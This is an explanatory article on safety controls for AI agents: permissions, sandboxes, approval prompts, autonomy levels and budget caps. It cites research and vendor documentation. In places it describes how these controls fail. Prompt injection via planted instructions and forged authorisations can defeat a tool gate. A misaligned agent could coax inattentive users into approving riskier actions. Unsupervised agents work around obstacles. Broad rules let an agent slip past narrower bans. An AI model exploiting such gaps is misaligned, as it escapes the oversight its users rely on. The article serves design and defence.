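# Limits on AI agents: temperature, tool permissions, autonomy levels, step limits and budget caps as safety controls

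## How an agent runs, and which settings limit it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to complete a task. A language model by itself only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers therefore surround it with a harness, which is software that reads the model's output, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results to the model. This cycle is called the agent loop, and each pass through it is a step, also known as a turn or an iteration. A coding agent may need four steps to fix a bug and dozens to reorganise a program. It can read and change files, run commands and contact other computers as it works.

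Developers and users restrict how the agent's loop runs by choosing which tools the agent can use, when it must ask for permission, how many steps it may take, how much it may spend and, on some models, how random its choices are. These settings act at different points in the loop.

### One task, step by step

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its coding agent, Claude Code, gives a small example. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file.

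The harness first sends the model this request, together with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier conversation. The model then generates a response. During generation, a number called temperature sets how random the model's choice of each next token is, and effort, a setting on recent models, controls how much the model reasons at each step. In the example, the response contains a tool call, a structured request to run the project's tests.

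Nothing has happened on the computer yet. Before running the command, the harness checks its tool permissions, which are rules that allow a tool or certain uses of it, deny them, or require approval first. If approval is required, the harness pauses and shows an approval prompt. According to Anthropic, the prompt for a test command in Claude Code's Manual mode displays the command and lets the user allow it once, allow similar commands from then on, or refuse. The user can often hand these decisions to a reviewer model, a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action. Recent versions of Claude Code use a reviewer model by default in interactive sessions.

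Once the command runs, a sandbox (an isolated environment) can restrict which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system applies these restrictions to shell commands and any programs they start. The agent's file-editing tool runs outside this sandbox, so permission rules have to govern it.

The tests run, three fail, and the harness returns the output to the model, which completes the first step. In the second step, the agent reads auth.ts and its test file. In the third, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth response reports the fix in plain text, and the loop ends because the response contains no tool call.

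By default, the loop stops when the model produces a response without a tool call. The harness does not check whether the task is complete, and an agent that keeps requesting tools keeps running. Step limits and spending caps let the harness stop the run between steps if the number of steps or the cost so far has reached a maximum. In the example, a limit of two steps would have stopped the agent after it had read the files and before it edited anything. The user would have received an error status, the cost and an identifier for resuming the session, but no final answer. A step limit counts passes through the loop, not actions, so the third step of the example counts as one step although it contained both an edit and a test run.

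Neither limit applies in Anthropic's kit unless the developer sets it. Anthropic considers this fine for well-scoped tasks, but warns that an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can run long, and recommends a budget for agents in production. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time for that company's agent software. There too, a run is unlimited unless the developer declares a budget.

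Unlike an exhausted limit, a denied action does not end the run. When a permission rule blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### What each setting limits

People set limits mostly to prevent four failures. In a runaway loop, the agent keeps repeating model or tool calls because no effective limit stops it. Overspending can happen without repetition, when a legitimate task costs more than its owner intended. An unsupervised action is one that a person would have wanted to see first. Access beyond the task means that the agent can reach files, systems or data that the work does not require. This violates the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the access a task requires.

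| Setting | What it limits | Who enforces it | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Randomness in the choice of each token | Provider | None of the four directly |
| Effort | Reasoning at each step | Model | Overspending, in part |
| Tool permission | Which tools the agent can use, and for what | Harness | Access beyond the task |
| Autonomy level, set through approval prompts | How far the agent acts without a person | Harness | Unsupervised action |
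| Reviewer model | Which proposed actions go ahead | Harness, following the reviewer model's verdict | Unsupervised action |
| Sandbox | Files, networks and systems within reach of a running command | Operating system | Access beyond the task |
| Step limit | Number of passes through the loop | Harness | Runaway loop |
| Spending cap | Money or tokens for a run, session or account | Harness, or provider for an account | Overspending; runaway loop |
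| Output cap per request | Tokens that the model generates in one response | Provider | Overspending within one request |
| Advisory budget | Tokens that the model aims to use over the whole loop | Model | Overspending, in part |

Most settings in the table address only one kind of failure. An agent with a strict spending cap can still delete the wrong file in its first step, before it has spent much. An agent in a tight sandbox can still repeat the same failing test all night.

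### Enforced and advisory limits

The enforcement column groups together two different kinds of limit, enforced and advisory. An enforced limit is applied by something outside the agent's model, which stops the action or the run whatever the model outputs. An advisory limit is information given to the model, which changes what the model is likely to do, but nothing stops it if it does something else.

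An instruction in a prompt is advisory. "Do not touch the production database" reaches the model as text, alongside the user's request, the contents of files and the results of earlier commands. The model generates its next action from all of that text, and no component checks the action against the instruction before the harness runs it. Anthropic says that instructions to Claude Code shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. In a long run, an instruction can also be lost. When the conversation approaches the maximum length the model can process, Anthropic's harness replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early on. Developers can keep a rule in the model's input by putting it in a file that the harness sends with every request, but the rule is still advisory.

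Token limits can be advisory or enforced. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory token budget for the whole agent loop, with a running countdown that lets the model pace itself and finish in good order. Anthropic calls this budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and notes that the model may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. A maximum on output tokens is enforced and cuts the response off when the model reaches it, but it applies to each request separately, and a run can contain many requests. A developer who uses both therefore still needs a spending cap in the harness to put a hard limit on the whole run.

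A tool can also enforce limits itself. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026), two researchers at the German institute fortiss, describe "tool fencing", in which a tool checks each call against its own rules. For example, a tool that writes to case records might reject any call that tries to fill in a field reserved for human staff. However many times the model attempts the call, the tool rejects it before any record changes.

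An enforced limit can cover less than its author supposes. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of a command, so a rule that blocks a program in its usual form may miss the same program in another form. Anthropic says that such a rule is not a security boundary and points users who need one to the sandbox. When a reviewer model checks the agent's actions, the harness blocks whatever the reviewer rejects, but each decision still depends on a model's judgement, and Anthropic warns that this mode does not guarantee safety.

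### How far the settings resemble hyperparameters

In machine learning, a hyperparameter is a value that developers choose, such as the size of each adjustment during training, rather than one the model learns from data. Agent settings are similar in that people choose them for a given deployment and find the right values by trial, because no theory predicts them. For advisory budgets, Anthropic tells developers to run a representative set of tasks without a budget, record what each one uses, start from the 99th percentile (the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds) and then test higher or lower values.

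The settings also interact. Effort controls how deeply the model reasons at each step, and an advisory budget guides how much it does in total. Reasoning counts against the budget, so the model reasons less as the budget runs down. Some interactions affect safety directly. If a Claude Code user turns on the sandbox and keeps its default options, sandboxed shell commands generally run without an approval prompt, even if the user has written a rule that requires one for every shell command. Anthropic treats the sandbox's restrictions as a substitute for asking for approval. A user who adds a sandbox for extra protection therefore also removes most of these prompts, perhaps without meaning to.

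Temperature is the setting most like an ordinary hyperparameter, since it changes how the model generates text without changing what the agent is allowed to do. An older Anthropic reference page gives a range from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and notes that even 0 does not make results fully deterministic. Some recent models no longer let developers change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, a log of changes to the company's services, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports the same kind of error from a small GPT-5 model. Anthropic's *Release notes*, however, imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

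Unlike a hyperparameter, a permission gives an agent authority to act on other people's files, money and records. A poor choice of hyperparameter gives a worse model, which the developer can detect in tests and retrain. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT services, defines each level of autonomy as a grant of authority. In simplified notation, level k is Aₖ = (Rₖ, Wₖ, Gₖ), where Rₖ is the set of tools that only read, Wₖ is the set of tools that can change something, and Gₖ is the set of checks that the agent cannot bypass. Each level also has further requirements, including execution budgets, the evidence needed for an action, plans for undoing changes, and audit.

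How people should choose these values depends on how much authority the agent has. Trial and error suits an advisory budget, where a bad trial wastes tokens or cuts a task short, but it is much less suitable for write access to a live system, where the trial itself can do the damage. Developers can't rely on published results for this either. Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop, where a wrong setting does the most harm.

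For settings that control an agent's authority, it also matters who may set them, which is rarely a concern for a learning rate. Claude Code does not apply the "allow" rules that come with a shared project until the user marks the folder as trusted, but it applies "deny" and "ask" rules immediately because they only restrict the agent. Administrators can impose rules that individual users cannot override.

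### Autonomy and agency

Discussions of how much freedom an agent has often treat autonomy and agency as the same thing. Autonomy is how little a person is involved while the agent works. Agency is the range of tools the agent can use, information it can see and changes it can make. Safin and Balta place each on its own five-level scale and give examples in which one is high and the other low.

Their "Supertool" has high agency and little autonomy. It can update a database record or send a formal notification, both of which may be hard to undo, but a human operator triggers every step. Their "Autonomous Monitor" has high autonomy and little agency. It continuously scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard without anyone's approval, but it has only read access to outside sources and cannot alter an official record.

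In lecture slides on agent permissions, UT Austin teachers draw nearly the same distinction with two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and apply them to both Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The word "permission" blurs this distinction because it covers both rules that deny a tool, which reduce agency, and rules that require approval, which reduce autonomy. Approval also doesn't make an action easier to reverse, so a payment that a manager approved is as hard to recover as one the agent made alone.

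Autonomy and agency can vary separately, but Safin and Balta argue that designers should set them together. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances a person has to correct its errors, so it will work reliably only if its agency stays within what the model can handle alone. Narrower access can in turn justify less supervision. They illustrate this with a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible office. Its designers blocked writes unrelated to that job. Once the sorting had become accurate enough, they limited human review to items on which the system's confidence was low. The argument is plausible but thinly supported. It rests on two worked examples, and Safin and Balta describe their curves relating autonomy to agency as qualitative, with measurement still to come.

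Designers disagree about what should do most of the limiting, and they fall into roughly four camps. Some would rely on a person, who understands the task's purpose and can refuse a harmful action before it happens. Others prefer fixed rules outside the model, because a boundary or quota holds regardless of what the model outputs or how inattentive its user becomes. A third camp would have a second model review each action, arguing that people tire of approving actions and fixed rules cannot weigh context. The fourth would let the agent make many of the decisions about how to pace its work and when to ask the user, because it has the fullest record of the work in progress and can adjust as the task changes.

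## The case for asking a person: approval prompts and autonomy levels

The case for putting a person in control rests on the person's knowledge, responsibility and authority. The person knows what the task is for, including much that the written request leaves out. The person also bears the consequences, since nobody can sue or dismiss a language model. The agent's authority over files, accounts and money comes from someone else, who can reasonably ask to see how the agent will use it. An approval prompt lets the person refuse an action before it happens, when there is nothing to undo.

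Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models as agents, provides some evidence for the first point. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of the interruptions sampled). When the agent stopped by itself, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to ask about vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to request missing credentials or access (12%). A model sorted the cases into these categories, so the percentages are approximate, but users evidently often have information or authority that the agent needs.

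### The argument against full autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, take this reasoning furthest. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control a user gives an agent, the greater the risks to people, and that developers should therefore never let users give up all control.

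Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools and their inputs, then decides which available functions to run, when to run them, and whether to continue. At the top, it writes and runs new code, and the system alone is in control. They consider this last step decisive because developers who control the code available to an agent can rule out some harms in advance, for instance by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create security breaches the developers did not foresee.

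The paper compares the levels using statements about agents from research, industry surveys, product marketing and news. It assesses how 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, fare as autonomy rises. Some of the results are mixed, since a more autonomous agent can also help with more tasks. The paper concludes that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy. One reason is that actions that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. Another is that guardrails cover only what people anticipated when they wrote them, while the agent can keep creating processes outside them.

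Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how often harm occurs at each level, so their case that risk rises with autonomy is stronger than their case that it becomes unacceptable at a particular level. It is also unclear which agents they would prohibit. Coding agents write and run new code, which would put them at the top of the scale, yet many work in sandboxes or stop for approval. The written definition covers only agents that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, the prohibition applies to a coding agent only when its user has switched the constraints off.

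Supporters of full autonomy hope it could compensate for human error or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, if it is ever built, but this restates their conclusion more than it defends it. Their historical example is more persuasive. In 1980, computer systems falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered that the alarm was false. Those people had a second source of information, though, and a user who sees only an agent's proposed command may have little to check it against.

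### The oversight duty in EU law

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty, though a much more limited one than Mitchell and colleagues would want. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* covers only high-risk AI systems, and whether an agent counts as high-risk depends largely on its use. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment among the high-risk areas. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore probably fall under the duty, while one that fixes failing tests normally would not.

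Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The law requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not generally require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, however, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt from this check if it is disproportionate under the law.

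None of this applies yet. The duty was to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products that EU safety law already regulates.

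*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. The Act's drafters evidently knew that oversight could fail, because they mentioned automation bias in the article that requires it, but telling people about a bias does not remove it.

### Five levels of autonomy

There are many levels of autonomy between a person approving every action and approving none, and engineers ranked them long before language models existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale for how a person and a computer could share decisions when controlling undersea vehicles remotely. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. In the middle, the computer chooses an action but carries it out only if the person approves. Near the top, the computer acts first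 and then decides whether to tell the person what it did.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a similar scale, with five levels, each named after the role that remains for the user.

| User's role | What the agent does alone | What the user can still do | Problem left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Gives help on request; may suggest actions | Plan and direct all the work | Detecting when a choice depends on the user's preferences |
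| 2. Collaborator | Plans and carries out its share of the tasks | Edit the plan and the agent's work; take over at any time | Handing tasks over smoothly |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and works for long periods, asking for advice | Comment, request changes or pause, but not take over directly | Knowing when to consult the user |
| 4. Approver | Everything except consequential actions and obstacles it cannot resolve | Choose in advance what needs approval; approve or refuse; supply credentials | Preventing rubber-stamping; recognising which actions are consequential |
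| 5. Observer | Everything | Read activity logs; use an emergency off-switch | Showing users when to use the switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The levels differ most clearly when the agent meets an article it cannot open. The collaborator's agent reports the paywall, and the user decides whether to skip the article. The consultant's agent asks for sign-in details that only the user has. The approver's agent also asks for login details, but otherwise ignores what it cannot reach. The observer's agent has nobody to ask, so it tries to get past the obstacle in different ways or changes its approach to avoid it. That may be harmless for a missing article, but some obstacles are deliberate, and an agent that cannot ask has no way to find out which ones are.

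Only the autonomy level changes in this example, which supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes work that requires expertise and for which somebody must be accountable. The approver level suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions.

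They are more open to full autonomy than Mitchell and colleagues are. They accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but think it may be justified in closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. They also suggest that users could make the result worse if the information is too complex for them.

A lower autonomy level does not always mean lower risk, because requiring approval reduces risk only to the extent that the approver might refuse. Feng and colleagues imagine one agent that can earn money by itself and another that fails alone but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval. They argue that the two agents pose similar risks.

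Regulating agents by autonomy level also requires a way to measure that level. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks, first without help and then with increasing user involvement, until it reaches a required success rate. An outside body could use the result to certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The proposal is a sketch without test results, and a new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

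### Permission modes in two coding agents

Users choose a coding agent's level of autonomy mainly through permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking. The table below compares the modes in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* with the nearest combinations of settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the Codex documentation as of June 2026.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
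|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change | Manual mode, in which only reading needs no approval | Read-only sandbox with the "untrusted" approval policy |
| Accept edits only | Accept-edits mode | Sandbox that allows edits in the project folder, with the "untrusted" policy |
| Plan first | Plan mode | Read-only mode |
| Approve everything | Bypass mode | Full access with the "never" policy |

The names of these modes can be misleading. Claude Code's accept-edits mode also approves common file commands within the working folder, including ones that delete files. Bypass mode removes almost all prompts, but rules that deny a tool or explicitly require a prompt still apply. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. OpenAI likewise advises against running Codex with neither a sandbox nor approvals.

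In Codex, users set agency through the sandbox and autonomy through the approval policy. With a read-only sandbox and the "never" policy, the agent never stops for approval but can only read files. For folders under version control, where users can restore earlier versions, OpenAI recommends an intermediate setting called "on-request". The agent then edits files and runs commands freely within the project, but asks before it edits anything outside it or uses the network. For other folders, OpenAI recommends read-only access. By default, Codex sends approval prompts to the user, while Claude Code now starts in auto mode, in which a reviewer model checks the agent's actions.

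Plan mode moves the user's main decision to the start of the task. Claude Code explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit source files until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, ask for changes or accept it. Accepting the plan also sets the mode, which determines which actions need approval from then on. According to Anthropic, the options include reviewing each edit and switching the session to auto mode. A user who accepts a good plan may therefore also be accepting many actions that are not in it.

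These modes match the five levels only loosely, and a single session can pass through several levels. Someone who edits the agent's plan acts much like a collaborator. Once the agent starts carrying out the plan, that person becomes an approver or little more than an observer.

### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study shows how people use this freedom across millions of interactions. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but could examine only individual tool calls on its public API, through which other developers use its models.

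Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of Claude Code sessions ran with full auto-approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn in this study is longer than a step of the agent loop. It lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

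A change in how users supervise the agent could explain why those who trust it more also interrupt it more. A user who approves each action can correct the agent by refusing, and so rarely needs to interrupt. Without prompts, interrupting becomes the main way to correct a run in progress. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight, and that many now monitor the agent and step in when needed instead of approving each action.

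This explanation is plausible, but the data are also consistent with others. Anthropic counts auto-approval by session and interruptions by turn, and the published figures do not show whether the same sessions account for both the auto-approval and the interruptions. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Even at 9%, the user lets more than nine turns in ten run without interruption. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, describes experienced users as not intervening much more often.

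The comparison also mixes experience with heavy use. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time the study appeared would have taken about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from casual users from the start. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people adjusting the product to their taste. New users now start in auto mode, so the 20% figure probably no longer describes them.

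Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median stayed around 45 seconds. The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed. These turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

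On the public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals but only 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. But less intervention can accompany better work. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

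All of this comes from one provider, and the Claude Code findings overwhelmingly concern software. Code is unusually easy to supervise because a user can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output can take as much expertise as producing it, so users there may find it harder to replace approval with monitoring.

### Fewer prompts at more important points

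Approval prompts depend on the user's attention, which declines when prompts are frequent. Someone who has just approved fifty harmless commands has little reason to read the next one closely. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping", and add that a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time. Improving an agent could therefore lead people to check it less carefully.

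Defenders of human approval can accept all this and have the agent ask less often. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the sandbox as a way to reduce "approval fatigue", because the agent does routine work inside a boundary the user has already accepted and asks only when it needs to cross it. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's own use of Codex, in which the agent can contact expected network destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Reviewing a plan first reduces the number of decisions further, because the user can correct a misunderstanding once, before it affects dozens of edits.

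A small number of approval prompts might be enough. Of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled on its public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a harness could identify exactly those calls and prompt only for them, the user would see about one prompt per 125 calls. In practice, it would need to prompt more often, because reversible actions can also do damage. A faulty change to a website, for example, can keep customers out until somebody undoes it.

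Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action, because it expects this to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer that they focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run with less friction, but Article 14 takes much the same approach, except for biometric identification.

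An agent that asks for approval less often must ask at the right moments, but Feng and colleagues leave open how it can reliably recognise a consequential action. Codex always requires approval for connected-app tools marked as destructive, but this works only if the tool's developer has marked it correctly. Prompts for consequential actions also miss a series of small steps that are harmful only in combination. If the user approves a plan instead, they do so before the agent has discovered everything it will encounter. Whichever moments a designer chooses, most actions will run without anyone checking them first, so their safety will depend on what the agent can access.

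## The case for fixed boundaries: tool permissions and sandboxes

Supporters of fixed boundaries argue for deciding in advance what an agent can access and having something other than the model enforce those limits. An agent with no means of deleting customer records cannot delete them, even if the model misreads the task, follows an instruction planted in a web page or concludes that the records are unnecessary.

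The argument is much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed eight design principles for protecting data on computers. Two matter most here: least privilege, which they applied to every program and user, and complete mediation, which requires every access to every object to be checked for authority. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a web page that quotes the original text, calls complete mediation the core of access control today. The two principles depend on each other, since access checks achieve little if a program can bypass them or is permitted to do everything.

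Saltzer and Schroeder also define two terms that apply well to agents. "Confinement" means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. A network limit confines an agent that reads private files in this way. A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement, much as an approval prompt does.

The harness is the natural place to check an agent's tool calls, because they all pass through it. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorises them. They say that this makes an agent easier to govern and inspect but does not formally guarantee safety. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, find that a good deal of recent work is also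 moving towards enforcing boundaries in software instead of describing them in a prompt.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

The simplest restriction is to leave a tool out. The harness sends the model a description of each available tool, and if it also rejects calls to any other tool, the model cannot use the ones left out.

Permission rules govern the tools that remain, and more than one rule can match the same call. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches.

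Because ask rules are checked before allow rules, a team can allow every command of git, a program that tracks versions of code, and still add an ask rule for "git push", which sends changes to a shared copy. The agent can then record changes locally without a prompt, but each push produces one. An allow rule cannot make an exception to a ban, however, because deny rules are checked first. If the team denies every use of curl, a program that transfers data over a network, an allow rule for one trusted address has no effect. The team has to write a narrower ban instead, which is inconvenient but prevents anyone from cancelling a ban by hastily adding an allow rule.

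Permission rules can cover the arguments of a call (the inputs the model supplies) as well as the tool. Anthropic's sample settings allow the agent to run a project's tests and style check. They block curl and the reading of particular files and folders that typically hold passwords and keys, but the agent can still read the rest of the project.

A rule that checks each tool call separately can miss harm caused by several calls together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send emails. A user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain why, which reveals the appointment. Each call is within the agent's permissions, and no attacker is involved.

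Doshi and colleagues propose rules that govern sequences of tool calls and the data that moves between them. For an agent that reschedules meetings, such rules could keep private details out of emails, require an email to every attendee after a change, allow the first of those emails without a prompt, and require the user's confirmation if private information seems necessary. They tested a model of this design in Alloy, a language for checking the logic of designs. Without the rules, the checker quickly found leaks. With them, it found no violation in any sequence up to the length it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The test did not cover a working agent, and the design assumes that tools correctly label their data as private or public. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, does not require such labels.

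### How one rule can allow everything

A permission rule can allow more than its wording suggests. For example, a developer's agent might keep asking to run small Python programs, one to count the lines in a log and another to reformat a data file. To stop the prompts, the developer allows any command that starts with "python". This rule looks no broader than one that allows the project's tests, but it lets the agent run any Python program.

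The python command, however, is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. That code can read, change or delete any file that the developer's account can, start other programs and send data over the network. The harness checks the text of the command against its rules and, because the command starts with "python", runs it without examining what the code does.

Once a developer allows an agent to run Python, the developer's other rules may protect very little. Suppose those rules block curl and block reading the password file. They still apply when the agent calls curl or the file-reading tool directly, but they don't govern what a Python program does. The settings appear to protect the network and the passwords, but in effect the agent can do anything its account can do. The same problem arises with any program whose purpose is to run other code.

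One remedy is to allow a single named script and prevent the agent from editing it. Another is to keep the broad rule but run the agent's commands in a sandbox. If the sandbox permits connections only to approved addresses, the operating system blocks all others, whichever program requests them.

### What products let users restrict

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) catalogues the security controls in 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Sixteen of the products let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, the most common of the five kinds of control counted. Fifteen had approval prompts. The catalogue relies on public documentation, so it may omit undisclosed controls.

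The boundaries fall into six groups.

| What the boundary covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools and commands | Copilot CLI has options that allow or deny a tool |
| Files and folders | Windsurf reads a list of files that the agent must ignore |
| Networks | Codex starts with network access off |
| Execution environments | Manus works in an isolated virtual machine in the cloud |
| Code repositories and cloud resources | Devin's users choose which repositories it can access |
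| Online services and credentials | Google's agent kit uses credentials that cover only certain functions |

Credentials matter most when the agent acts on a remote service. A sandbox controls whether a request leaves the machine, but not what the service does with it. If the agent's database account is read-only, the database rejects a deletion even if the harness and the sandbox both let the request through. Wang and colleagues note that Amazon recommends read-only database access for agents on its Bedrock service.

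They also rank boundaries by how hard they are to bypass. Checks in the application are the weakest, because a software bug or a successful prompt injection (an instruction hidden in content that the agent reads) can defeat them. Checks in the framework around the agent rank slightly higher. Next come operating-system sandboxes, which an attacker can bypass only through a flaw in the operating system, and then virtual machines and containers, which an attacker must find a way to escape. Access rules on a cloud platform rank highest. The ranking is based on judgement rather than measurement, and a badly configured cloud account may protect less than careful checks in the application. Products typically combine two or three of these layers, so a mistake in one does not necessarily expose everything.

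### Experiments that hide tools until the agent needs them

Most products fix the list of tools before the agent starts. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) argues that the harness should recalculate the list at every step. An agent summarising an email doesn't need tools for sending or deleting email. If it has them while reading an attacker's message, only the model's refusal prevents it from carrying out an instruction hidden in it.

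Their method describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it produces, its risk and any authorisation it requires. At each step, the harness searches for the lowest-scoring path of tools from the current state to the goal. The score of a path π is

score(π) = Σ cᵢ + λ Σ risk(tᵢ),

where cᵢ is the cost of using tool tᵢ (always 1 in the experiments), and the risk is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk one and 4 for a high-risk one. The operator chooses λ, which determines how long a detour the harness will accept to avoid risk. With λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the harness prefers any safe path that is less than eight steps longer.

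The harness then takes F, the set of tools that could come next on the chosen path, and shows the model only

V = {tᵢ ∈ F : tᵢ is low-risk, or αᵢ ⊆ s},

where αᵢ is the set of authorisations that the tool requires and s is the set of facts established so far. The tool for sending email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient and stays hidden until that fact is in s. If no tool passes the test, the harness offers one that can establish the missing authorisation. If no trusted tool can do so, it withholds the risky action and requests outside help.

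Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. They planted hostile instructions in 80 of the tasks, where a risky tool looked useful before the agent was authorised to use it. They first tested a worst-case agent, a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible.

| Tools that the agent can see | Medium- and high-risk tools visible per step | Planted instructions that succeeded | Tasks completed |
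|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten closest keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Next on the path, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Next on the path, with the risk gate, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Next on the path, with the risk gate, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

At λ = 0.5, the harness sometimes planned a short route through a risky tool and then withheld that tool, so the task failed. Iyer and Babu also ran the 80 harder tasks with seven language models. For every model, the gate cut the attack success rate from 25% to zero, and all the tasks that needed a risky tool still succeeded. Token use rose by about 17% on average.

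The zero is close to true by definition, since an agent cannot call a tool that the harness neither shows nor accepts. The 25% is the share of the 80 tasks into which Iyer and Babu had written a risky shortcut, so it does not estimate the danger in practice. A more useful test let the planted text forge the authorisation, and the attack rate returned to 25%, the same as with no gate. Safety under this method therefore depends on who can issue an authorisation. The benchmark requires little for this, since it lists reading a file as the step that establishes approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu assume that approval comes from verified data or an explicit action by the user, but a real deployment would have to ensure this. They have not yet tried the method on anyone else's benchmark.

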